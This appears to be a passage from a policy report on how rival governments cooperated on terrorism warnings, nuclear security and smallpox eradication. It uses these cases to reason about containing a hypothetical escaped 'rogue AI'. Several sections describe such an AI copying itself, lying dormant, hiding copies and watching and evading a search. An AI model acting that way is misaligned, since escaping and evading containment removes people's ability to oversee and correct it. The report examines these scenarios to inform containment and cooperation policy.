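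Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) blames Tehran in its headline, but the outlet opposes the Iranian government, and little public evidence shows what Iranian officials did with the warning. After the bombing, an aide to Iran's president blamed the United States and Israel. Islamic State claimed the attack the next day. Iran then retaliated against targets that did not belong to the branch of Islamic State responsible, according to Terrorism Monitor's *Iran Attacks Non-ISKP Targets in Retaliation for Kerman Bombing*. The warning does not seem to have made Iran trust the United States more.

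The warning to Russia two months later is the best documented. On 6 March, American officials told the Russians that Islamic State was planning an attack and that Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, was a potential target. One official told The Washington Post that the warning also mentioned a synagogue. The Russians seem to have taken the warning seriously at first. On 7 March, the FSB announced that it had prevented an attack on a synagogue in Moscow. A 15-year-old who worked in the Crocus cloakroom later recalled that managers had told staff what to do in an attack, and that guards had searched visitors more strictly, with dogs.

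On 7 March, the American embassy publicly advised Americans in Moscow to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. No attack came in those two days. On 19 March, just after winning a presidential election, Putin told FSB leaders that such Western warnings were "outright blackmail", meant to frighten and destabilise Russian society. At the same meeting he ordered more work against terrorism, as Interfax's *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations* records, but he put the war in Ukraine first. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. Specialised police took over an hour to arrive and then waited more than 30 minutes before going in.

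Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said that the American information had been "too general" to identify the attackers. American officials said anonymously that it had named the hall. Both accounts could be true, because the Americans could have known the venue without knowing who would attack it or when. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* reports that the warning was right about the place but imprecise about the time.

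Putin's distrust of the United States is probably only part of the reason Russia failed to prevent the massacre. Some American officials guessed that the Russians had relaxed once the first few days passed without an attack, which may have been before Putin's speech. Iran, which is friendly with Russia, reportedly sent a vaguer warning, and that didn't help either. Wilde (2024), in *Moscow’s Lies in a Crisis Don’t Just Mask Failure. They Reinforce It*, points to a political system that values loyalty over competence in its security services. An FSB officer would have taken a risk by asking for more guards because of a warning the president had just called blackmail.

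The embassy's public alert may also have made the private warning harder for Russia to accept. Under a policy adopted after the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, American officials generally cannot warn their own staff of a threat without also telling other Americans. But an embassy telling people to avoid crowds a week before an election could easily look like political interference. In 2017 and 2019, by contrast, Putin could announce a success with the suspects already in custody.

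After the attack, Putin and other Russian officials suggested without evidence that Ukraine was involved. American officials avoided presenting the warning as a sign of friendship. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that the United States had been obliged to pass on what it knew but that there would be no closer security partnership with Russia (Flade, 2024, *Was ist „Duty to Warn“?*). The duty-to-warn rule let Kirby explain why Washington had helped an enemy without defending a general policy of doing so.

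### A quieter warning in 2026

In February 2026, Putin said that Ukraine's intelligence services and "their foreign handlers" had undoubtedly carried out most of the previous year's terrorist acts in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls for Stronger Security Measures to Protect Officials* (2026). Eight months later, his security service, the FSB, accepted another American warning. On 31 October, the US embassy announced a threat to the Tsaritsyno museum and park in Moscow. Xinhua's *US provides information on possible terrorist attack in Moscow* (2026) reported that the FSB confirmed receiving the information through "partner channels".

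The museum closed for a day, citing "technical reasons". The FSB detained a teenager who had posted a TikTok video of himself in a balaclava, holding what looked like an automatic weapon, along with photographs of the park and the caption "I found a place". The FSB thanked the Americans for the warning, according to Meduza's *Teenager’s TikTok video prompted U.S. warning of possible Moscow terrorist attack* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called such warnings normal work for intelligence services and recalled that Russia had once warned the United States too, according to Коммерсантъ's *Лавров заявил о продолжении контактов между спецслужбами России и США* (2026).

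This warning was about as easy to give and act on as a warning can be. The evidence was a video on a public platform, so the Americans probably had little to hide about how they found it. The Russians had to close one park and find one boy. Neither side had to concede anything about Ukraine. The warning worked even though it came in the fifth year of a war in which the United States had armed Ukraine.

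### Who counts as a terrorist

The three governments disagreed more about who was a terrorist than about whether to fight terrorism. China wanted its enemies in Xinjiang, in the far west of the country, recognized as terrorists. Many Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of the region, resent Chinese rule, and some have attacked officials and civilians. In January 2002, Beijing blamed "East Turkistan" forces, its name for violent separatists, for more than 200 attacks that had killed 162 people since 1990.

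In August 2002, the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, announced in Beijing that the United States would list one small group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organization. American officials explaining the decision blamed this group for the attacks that China had attributed to the separatists as a whole. They also said it had links to al-Qaeda and had planned to attack the American embassy in Kyrgyzstan. Critics suspected that Washington was trying to win Chinese goodwill before the Security Council debated Iraq. The United Nations listed the group on the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

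American officials never accepted the rest of China's definition. In December 2003, Beijing published its own list of four organisations and 11 people, including a Uyghur activist living in Germany. The United States did not list the other three organisations. In 2002 it had let Chinese officials question the 22 Uyghurs it was holding at Guantánamo Bay, but it later refused to send them to China, where they might have faced torture, and spent years looking for other countries to take them.

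From 2017, China held probably a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, which it presented as a measure against terrorism and extremism. In February 2018, American commanders announced air strikes on training camps in Afghanistan that they said the East Turkestan Islamic Movement used. But in November 2020, the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, removed the group from a US terrorist list, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. Chinese officials accused the United States of double standards, and the United Nations kept the group on its own list. Relations between Washington and Beijing had probably changed more between 2002 and 2020 than the group had.

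Russia had a similar quarrel with the United States. In 2003 Washington listed three Chechen groups as terrorist, but the following year it gave asylum to Ilyas Akhmadov, the separatists' foreign minister, whom Moscow considered a terrorist. Russia later applied the word much more widely, adding the opposition politician Alexei Navalny to its official list of terrorists and extremists in January 2022.

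The United States has also stretched the term. In 2019 it designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the country's armed forces, as a terrorist organisation, and Iran responded by designating American forces in the Middle East the same way. When the United States warned Iran about Kerman, it was trying to protect people mourning a man it regarded as a terrorist. It could do that because both governments opposed the bombing, even though they disagreed about who was a terrorist.

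### Why the cooperation shrank

Cooperation over American bases in Central Asia broke down first. In July 2005, Russia, China and four Central Asian states called on the United States to set a date for leaving the bases. Uzbekistan expelled the Americans later that year, after the United States criticised Uzbek troops for shooting protesters. The last Americans left their base in Kyrgyzstan in 2014. In spring that year, the United States suspended the commission through which American and Russian officials had discussed terrorism, because Russia had annexed Crimea.

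American officials tend to say that they gave more than they got. In their view, Russia often wanted help against its political opponents, and China offered little information in return for what it received. The State Department made this complaint about China in its report on terrorism in 2013. American priorities also changed, and by 2018 the Pentagon's official strategy ranked competition with other states above terrorism.

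In the Russian account, Russia helped the United States in 2001 and got nothing in return. That December, Bush announced he would withdraw from a treaty limiting missile defences. In 2003 he invaded Iraq over Russian objections, and in 2004 three former Soviet republics joined NATO. In 2015 Putin claimed that American agents had been in direct contact with militants from the North Caucasus. He offered no public proof, but if he believed this, he would have had good reason to look for a hidden motive behind an American warning.

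Chinese officials complain that Americans call an attack terrorism when the victims are Western but hesitate to do so when they are Chinese. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming. The American embassy's first statement condemned senseless violence but avoided the word "terrorism". The omission caused outrage in China, and the State Department used the word soon afterwards. To many Chinese, Pompeo's decision in 2020 confirmed that the United States had only ever cared about terrorists who threatened Americans.

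Each account is self-serving but partly right. Terrorism also never threatened the survival of any of the three states, and after the first few years they worried more about one another. The more ambitious cooperation depended on good relations, so it ended when relations worsened. Warnings continued because they required so little. Helping Moscow save concertgoers gave it no advantage over Washington, so relative gains were hardly a concern.

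### Warning a rival about an AI

If American officials warned Beijing about a rogue AI on the shipping firm's servers in Ningbo, they could list the infected machines, but they should be careful about predicting when it would act. The American warning before the Crocus attack was taken less seriously once the 48 hours it covered had passed, and copies of an AI could lie dormant for months.

The list would be easy to send, but it could expose a source. For example, the Americans might know about the servers because their spies had broken into the shipping firm. The current directive would allow an agency to stay silent to protect that source. Anything Beijing then published might also reach the AI, which could change its methods faster than a terrorist cell can change telephones.

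The duty to warn also probably would not apply. It covers planned killings, injuries and kidnappings, and a system that was quietly copying itself might not be planning to hurt anyone. It binds intelligence agencies, but an AI company may be the first to know. A similar rule for AI could require agencies and companies to pass on evidence of an escaped system, whichever country it was in. US officials could then give Kirby's answer when critics asked why they had helped China, and Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect a hidden motive.

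The comparison with terrorism is weakest on how much a country loses by acting on a warning. Russia lost a day's museum visitors by acting on the American warning about Tsaritsyno. China could lose weeks in the AI race by shutting down its largest data centres, so the Americans would do better to send the evidence first and leave any request for a shutdown until later.

The governments could disagree over the word "rogue" much as they did over "terrorist". American officials might apply it to powerful Chinese models that anyone can download and run, and that no developer can recall. China already wants genuine AI threats kept separate from commercial competition, and would probably see this as an attack on its companies. Even a simple trigger, such as a model running where its developer did not put it, would include legitimate uses like Hugging Face running a Chinese model on its own machines.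 A better test would be whether the owner of the machines had agreed to run the model. The shipping firm in Ningbo could answer that without anyone having to define "rogue".

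## Securing nuclear weapons and material on a rival's territory

A list of infected machines would help Chinese engineers clean the servers in Ningbo, but American officials could not tell from Washington whether the engineers had found every copy of the AI. To check or help, Americans would have to enter a rival's sensitive facilities. Governments have tried this most seriously with nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, American money and specialists helped destroy missiles and guard uranium across the former Soviet Union, while American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories. Washington and Moscow had also cooperated against nuclear dangers during the Cold War, but in ways that required much less access.

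### Locks against unauthorised use

By 1960, the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. A congressional committee inspected the bases that year and found American control over some weapons dangerously weak, the historian Leopoldo Nuti notes in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops handled it (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). These locks, later called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold.

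The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since a Soviet officer who fired one without orders could start a war neither government wanted. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American scientists could then discuss the idea with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings about the danger of nuclear war. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, though it is unclear how much American ideas influenced them.

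The Americans could tell Soviet engineers that a bomb should require a code without revealing how American bombs work. The details of the locks are more sensitive, because later locks sit deep inside the weapon, where a thief cannot bypass them without disabling the weapon. Explaining them fully would reveal part of its design.

In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought home a Chinese request for help with locks for nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy refused because it thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The legal argument looks weak, since the treaty's limits on help mainly apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first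 bomb in 1964. By 1994, Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that China might have got the technology from Russia.

### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Washington and Moscow also wanted to limit how many other countries had nuclear weapons. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), President Johnson hoped for a treaty, but the United States was trying to set up a nuclear-armed NATO force, and the Soviet Union feared anything that would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1966, the two governments worked out a compromise in which the United States dropped the force and the Soviet Union tolerated American weapons staying in Europe under American control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

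Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use game theory to explain why this worked. They argue that two common views of the treaty must both be right: that it is a grand bargain, in which countries give up the bomb because they prefer a world where few have it, and that it is a cartel, which the superpowers imposed on everyone else. A few countries would have wanted the bomb whatever the others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could manage it only because most countries complied willingly.

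The superpowers also had to act together. If Washington had pressured its allies to give up nuclear weapons while Moscow let its allies build them, the United States would have strained its alliances and gained little. In this account, both superpowers came to fear nuclear-armed allies because France and China became harder to manage once they had the bomb.

Nuti doubts that explanation. He thinks Moscow worried about West Germany much more than about China, and that Washington changed course mainly because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. If he is right, the two governments cooperated because each knew it was vulnerable, and the same knowledge would give them a reason to join forces against a rogue AI. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald points out that Coe and Vaynman's model describes a world with two superpowers, and asks whether China would want to collude with the United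 States as the Soviet Union did.

In 1977, the two governments colluded to stop South Africa from testing a nuclear weapon. On 6 August, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites had photographed the site a month earlier, but it is unclear when analysts noticed what was there. Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, thinks Moscow probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa by raising the matter. Soviet diplomats worked quietly with the Americans while the Soviet press accused the West of helping South Africa get the bomb. South Africa called off the test, though it later built six bombs.

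For much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior American and Soviet officials met every six months to discuss proliferation. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But when the two countries worked to stop South Africa from testing a nuclear weapon in 1977, neither had to open its own facilities. A rogue AI on servers in a third country might call for similar cooperation, but one inside an American or Chinese laboratory would be harder to deal with.

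### Cooperative Threat Reduction

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and for about three days cut him off from the equipment he would have needed to order a nuclear strike. By the end of December, the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving behind roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons, most in Russia but thousands in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* reports that it also left enough material for tens of thousands more bombs, and tens of thousands of people with sensitive nuclear expertise.

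Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying these weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in December 1991. Under the resulting programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, the United States first signed an agreement with each government. The June 1992 agreement with Russia exempted the Americans from Russian taxes and most legal liability, and let them check how Russia used what they supplied. The Pentagon then mostly paid companies for equipment and work, so Russia received relatively little cash.

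Russia kept custody of its warheads throughout, and the two sides arranged each job so that the Americans saw as little as possible of what Russia wanted to hide.

| Job | What the United States provided | What Americans could see |
|---|---|---|
| Moving warheads by rail | Armoured blankets, containers and safer railcars | The equipment, during audits |
| Destroying missiles, silos and submarines | Machinery and contractors | The missiles and silos, after Russia had removed the warheads |
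| Guarding warhead stores | Fences, sensors and training | At first very little, later some sites on short visits |
| Turning weapons uranium into fuel | Payment for the fuel | Uranium that Russia had already cut into shavings |

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. All of them had gone to Russia by November 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect the three countries' borders, a promise Russia broke when it seized Crimea in 2014. By 2013, the programme had helped to destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and about 30 submarines. It had also helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, which means taking them off their missiles or bombers. Russia decided what to do with the warheads afterwards, and Americans did not watch Russian workers take them apart.

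Kazakhstan inherited about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the Soviet Union, enough for roughly two dozen bombs, and kept it in a poorly guarded warehouse at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Kazakh officials told American diplomats about it in 1993. In the autumn of 1994, an American team of 31 spent about six weeks packing the uranium, and military transport planes flew it to the United States. The operation, called Project Sapphire, was kept secret from the public until the uranium had arrived. Washington had told Moscow beforehand, and Russia did not object.

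The largest quantity of material came from Russia itself. In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each, and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The fuel generated roughly a tenth of American electricity for about 15 years, and Russia earned about $17 billion from the sales.

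American monitors could visit the Russian plants and measure the uranium passing through them. Because Russian workers had already cut up the weapon parts, the monitors could confirm that the metal was weapons-grade without learning the shape of any part. Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that the diluted uranium did not go into American weapons.

### Scientists as go-betweens

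American and Russian weapons scientists began working together in 1992 and continued for two decades, according to Roth's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016). Hecker, who first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, thinks scientific research is the best place to start because it lets people build trust and a working relationship before they discuss anything dangerous. The laboratories worked together on physics, then on securing the uranium and plutonium at Russian sites. Soviet security had relied on fences, guards and fear of the police, which protected the material from outsiders better than from unpaid employees. The Americans helped install scales, seals and cameras, as well as radiation detectors at the gates, so that each site could count its material and notice if someone carried some out.

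Scientists could reach places diplomats could not, partly because they had little power to commit their governments. In 1994, the physicist Yang Fujia, who connected Hecker with China's weapons programme, told him he could come as a scientist and deal directly with the Chinese laboratory, or as an official and deal with Beijing, but must not mix the two.

The Russians also had more to offer than a poor country usually does. They had carried out 715 nuclear tests to the Americans' 1,054, and Hecker says the two sides worked as peers. But he also says the Americans were motivated mainly by fear of a nuclear security disaster, and he describes the Russian laboratories as demoralised and desperately short of money. Their weapons designers were looking for other jobs, so visitors who brought funding were bound to be welcome.

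### After Russia recovered

Cooperative Threat Reduction may not be good evidence of how great-power rivals would behave, mainly because Russia in the early 1990s was not competing for global leadership in the way China is now. Russia still had the weapons to destroy the United States, but it could hardly pay its nuclear workers, and its leaders wanted Western loans and friendship. In Grieco's terms, American officials had little reason to worry about relative gains, since the programme was destroying weapons that could have hit American cities.

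Russia's recovery is a rough test of this objection. In October 2012, after more than a decade of higher oil revenue, Moscow announced that it would not renew the 1992 agreement on its existing terms. The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower one allowed some work on guarding nuclear material to continue, but the Pentagon's work destroying missiles in Russia ended. In December 2014, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would stop accepting help with most of the remaining security work from 2015.

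By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and the United States had suspended some nuclear contacts and imposed sanctions. But the 2012 decision came well before these events. Russian officials resented the audits and liability terms, and they no longer needed the money. In November 2016, Hecker was still arguing in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that scientists from the two countries should work together on nuclear dangers, but the Russian government no longer wanted American help on the old terms.

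Powerful countries also admit inspectors. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. These inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea and stopped only when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had accepted these mutual inspections for years after it tired of giving one-sided access.

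The two governments could also still work together on a danger in another country. In September 2013, three months after the 1992 agreement expired, they agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared left the country in June 2014, three months after the annexation of Crimea. The removal continued despite the dispute over Ukraine, although Syria turned out to have hidden some of its weapons.

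### Exchanges with China

China was poorer than Russia in the early 1990s but rising, and neither China nor the United States saw the exchanges between their laboratories as a rescue. Chinese scientists had begun visiting Los Alamos in 1978. In June 1990, a year after Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests, four people from Los Alamos and an intelligence official from the Department of Energy visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker reports that three of the five visitors worked on foreign intelligence, and that the Chinese knew which two were weapons scientists.

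Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, in October 1994. He was worried about the security of its nuclear material and about accidents. He and his colleagues had concluded from talks with Chinese scientists that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. His hosts told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer.

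China carried out one of these tests during the week of his visit, without telling him. Research that Hecker now cites suggests the test demonstrated the principles behind a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did improve safety, by producing an explosive less likely to go off by accident. The series made Chinese weapons both safer and more capable, and an outsider could not easily have helped with safety without also helping with capability.

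The United States kept its official exchange programme with China much narrower than the one with Russia. Six government bodies oversaw it and limited it mainly to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, because they feared espionage and Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to protect and account for nuclear material.

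The programme collapsed the following year. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of several American warheads, including the advanced W-88. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Newspapers focused on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors held him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years.

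Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for 11 years and is not a neutral witness, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying there. But a physicist who had worked at the laboratory pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser research on a visit in 1985. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between the two countries' laboratories might be valuable for nuclear safety, and asked for a separate assessment of them. According to Hecker, Congress and the government ignored this advice.

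Later attempts to revive the exchanges failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted the American government to state in writing that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the US nuclear weapons agency, could get officials in the second Bush administration to accept "legal", but the Cox Report had persuaded too many of them that the United States could not have benefited. Qian would not drop his demand, because many Chinese had believed the report and even friends and relatives of the scientists who built China's bomb had come to think they had stolen it.

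The two sides had also wanted different things. Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the 20,000 people at his organisation worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. Hu hoped instead to cooperate on basic science, which would let China improve more cheaply. Hecker believes that China gained most from seeing how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that it later rebuilt its own weapons complex along American lines. He cites this as evidence that China relied on its own talent rather than theft. A sceptic could fairly reply that it also shows a rival can learn a lot from visiting laboratories, even if it sees no secrets.

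Cooperation with civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2011, they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Hecker thinks Chinese civilian experts passed on what they learned to the weapons sites, but concedes that Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

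The centre still operates, but rivalry has since derailed official American and Chinese work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. Thorpe, writing for the same organisation, says the official channels are down. In July 2026, the centre hosted unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

### A danger inside the rival's data centre

If a model escaped inside a Chinese AI company, Washington would be in a position similar to the one it was in in 1991. The danger would be inside some of China's most closely guarded facilities, Chinese engineers would have to deal with most of it, and Americans would want proof that they had. The case of the uranium shavings suggests how to get that proof. To confirm that a data centre is off, for example, inspectors could measure how much electricity it draws without looking at the models stored there.

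Inspectors could not confirm that a rogue AI was gone as easily as they could confirm the removal of uranium. Once the planes had carried 600 kilograms of uranium out of Ust-Kamenogorsk, nobody could use that metal in Kazakhstan again. Software can be copied, so a company could wipe every machine the inspectors knew about while another copy ran elsewhere, with or without the company's knowledge. China also could not send the model abroad for safekeeping, as Kazakhstan did with its uranium, without giving an American laboratory a working copy of a Chinese frontier model.

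Technical help could be as sensitive as access. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the sharing of nuclear locks as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer, but warns that such help could also advance China's AI. An engineer who explains how to keep a powerful model under control may have to explain how it plans, or how its developers trained it to follow instructions. RAND suggests that it may be safer to stick to non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. That would be sensible in ordinary times, but less useful to engineers in Ningbo who needed to know how an American model hides its copies. Even then, a list of the traces it leaves might reveal less than an explanation of how the model works.

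Rivals would also have little time to negotiate over a rogue AI. More than a year passed between Kazakhstan's first disclosure and Project Sapphire, but the uranium stayed where it was. A rogue AI could spread to other networks while lawyers were still negotiating liability for damage.

American officials have mostly been the visitors in efforts to secure nuclear weapons and material on a rival's territory. In February 1994, Chinese weapons scientists touring American laboratories asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur four years earlier, but the Department of Energy refused. In a rogue AI incident, the United States might again be asked to host. If an American model damaged hospitals in China, Beijing could ask to send specialists to the company that made it.

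## Joint action against disease: smallpox and COVID-19

China might more easily get specialists into an American AI company if an international organisation sent them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, to eradicate smallpox. But when COVID-19 broke out in 2020, the United States and China quarrelled over the WHO.

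### A Soviet proposal

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. By the 1950s, vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America, but travellers kept bringing it back. In May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's member states to eradicate it worldwide. They were meeting in Minneapolis, so he began with Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

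Soviet delegates had not attended these meetings since their country walked out of WHO a decade earlier. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from spreading at home by 1936, but infections from Afghanistan and Iran led to 537 recorded cases between 1950 and 1957, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating people in case it returned. Zhdanov argued that eradicating the disease would be cheaper, and his government offered 25 million doses of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

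The American delegates were unenthusiastic. Their government was funding much of a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviet Union had no role. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the historian Erez Manela describes the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to seize the initiative in international health. Member states voted unanimously for eradication in 1959 but provided almost no money. For several years, the programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

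Soviet persuasion had little to do with the United States' decision to support smallpox eradication. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists thought smallpox would be easier to eradicate. President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to improve his country's reputation, which the Vietnam War was damaging. In May 1965, he announced that the United States would help end smallpox by 1975. At home, officials defended health aid as a way to fight communism, which one of them said bred best in disease and poverty. Each superpower supported the campaign partly to compete with the other.

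Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to spend much on smallpox. WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible and feared that another failure would ruin the organisation's credibility. He requested $2.4 million for smallpox for 1967, and Manela suggests that he expected the rich countries to refuse. The Soviet Union supported a French proposal for about $1 million, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. Neither proposal won a two-thirds majority. Candau's full request then passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed, largely because developing countries supported it.

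### Vaccine, money and staff

Donald A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, took charge of the programme in Geneva in late 1966, although the Soviets had wanted a Russian. When Henderson asked the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, to keep supplying vaccine, Venediktov replied that they had checked him out and were satisfied that he was honest and a good scientist.

The Soviet Union gave other countries 1.4 billion doses of vaccine directly between 1958 and 1979, and almost 300 million more through WHO. These donations made up most of the roughly two billion doses the campaign used. The United States gave about 190 million doses, mainly to western and central Africa, where it also sent staff and paid for most of the equipment. WHO's *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* values American contributions from 1967 to 1979 at $25.0 million, Sweden's at $15.7 million and the Soviet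 Union's at $8.8 million. The Soviet figure is low partly because the accounts priced donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half what it cost industrialised countries to make. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study meant to inform US–China cooperation, gives a higher American total of $32 million.

According to WHO's *Lessons and Benefits*, international spending on eradicating smallpox came to $98 million, and the countries where the disease was spreading spent about another $200 million. The United States had spent about $150 million protecting itself from smallpox in 1968 alone. By a 1985 estimate, it was saving the equivalent of its entire contribution to the eradication campaign every 26 days.

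WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox in any year, though they guided as many as 150,000 local workers, according to WHO's *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*. The staff could not order any government to take part in the campaign.

### Surveillance and ring vaccination

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected area while setting up a system to find cases. Finding cases turned out to matter more. In India, Indonesia and Pakistan, more than three-quarters of people already had some immunity, and smallpox kept spreading among the rest.

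The programme therefore relied increasingly on what it called surveillance and containment, now better known as ring vaccination. Every health post had to report each week, even if it had seen no smallpox. When a case appeared, a team isolated the patient and vaccinated the household, other contacts and most people living nearby. The team also asked where the patient had caught the disease, then went there and did the same. In Brazil, each reported case led investigators to an average of 50 others. Schoolchildren were especially good informants because they knew who in their village was ill and were less guarded than adults. Henderson told VOA (2009) that searchers in India could eventually visit 90% of the houses in ten days.

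This method suited smallpox unusually well. Patients could infect others only once they had a rash, which villagers could recognise, and they usually infected just a few close contacts. About two weeks passed between one case and the next. At that rate, an unbroken chain of infection produced 25 to 50 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year had only 10 to 20 chains to break.

Engineers could try something similar against a rogue AI by isolating an infected machine, checking every machine it had contacted and tracing the one that had infected it. But an AI could copy itself in minutes, and its copies could lie dormant, whereas smallpox had no long-term carriers. The AI could also watch the search and avoid it. Engineers might have to disconnect whole networks before they knew which machines were infected. This would cost far more than vaccinating a village, and both governments would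 have to agree to it much sooner.

### Why the superpowers could share the work

The Soviet Union could produce smallpox vaccine while the United States paid for vehicles and epidemiologists, and neither had to wait for the other's soldiers or inspect the other's laboratories. The two countries had few secrets to protect, since WHO published a manual for making the vaccine. Protecting a child in Bihar also gave neither superpower an edge, so each had little reason to worry that the other would benefit more.

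Manela thinks the campaign also benefited from political neglect. Leaders in Washington and Moscow took little interest after approving it, which left mid-level officials such as Henderson and Venediktov free to solve problems between themselves. Both sides believed in progress through science, even though they disagreed about how to organise a society. WHO gave them a place to meet and was, in Manela's words, a "neutral receptacle for the credit", which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

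Henderson was careful to maintain good relations with the Soviet Union. He always credited it with starting the programme. When some Soviet vaccine proved to be of poor quality, he raised the problem privately and told his staff not to discuss such problems openly. WHO sent samples from suspected patients alternately to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, so it relied on both superpowers to learn where smallpox remained.

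According to Henderson, politics interfered only once, when a Soviet co-author insisted on keeping the staff's motto out of the final report. The motto, about finishing "the final inch", came from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Henderson helped write the official history, which naturally gives WHO a lot of credit. Manela found a more fragile relationship in the archives. Still, the vaccine kept arriving through the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East.

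The smallpox campaign is a weaker example of rivals uniting against a common danger than it first appears, because neither superpower had much smallpox at home and most victims lived in poorer countries. The superpowers joined to save money and gain prestige, and they could have left without putting many of their own citizens at risk. The campaign shows that rivals can keep a joint project going for years, but it doesn't show that fear of a common danger would lead them to start one.

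### Checking that smallpox was gone

Governments hid smallpox cases even though everyone stood to gain from eradication. According to WHO, Iran did so from 1970 to 1972, Iraq from 1971 to 1972, and Somalia in 1976. Henderson recalled that he got his reports on Somalia, then close to Moscow, from the Russian embassy. Soviet help also gave him a way to reach governments hostile to the United States.

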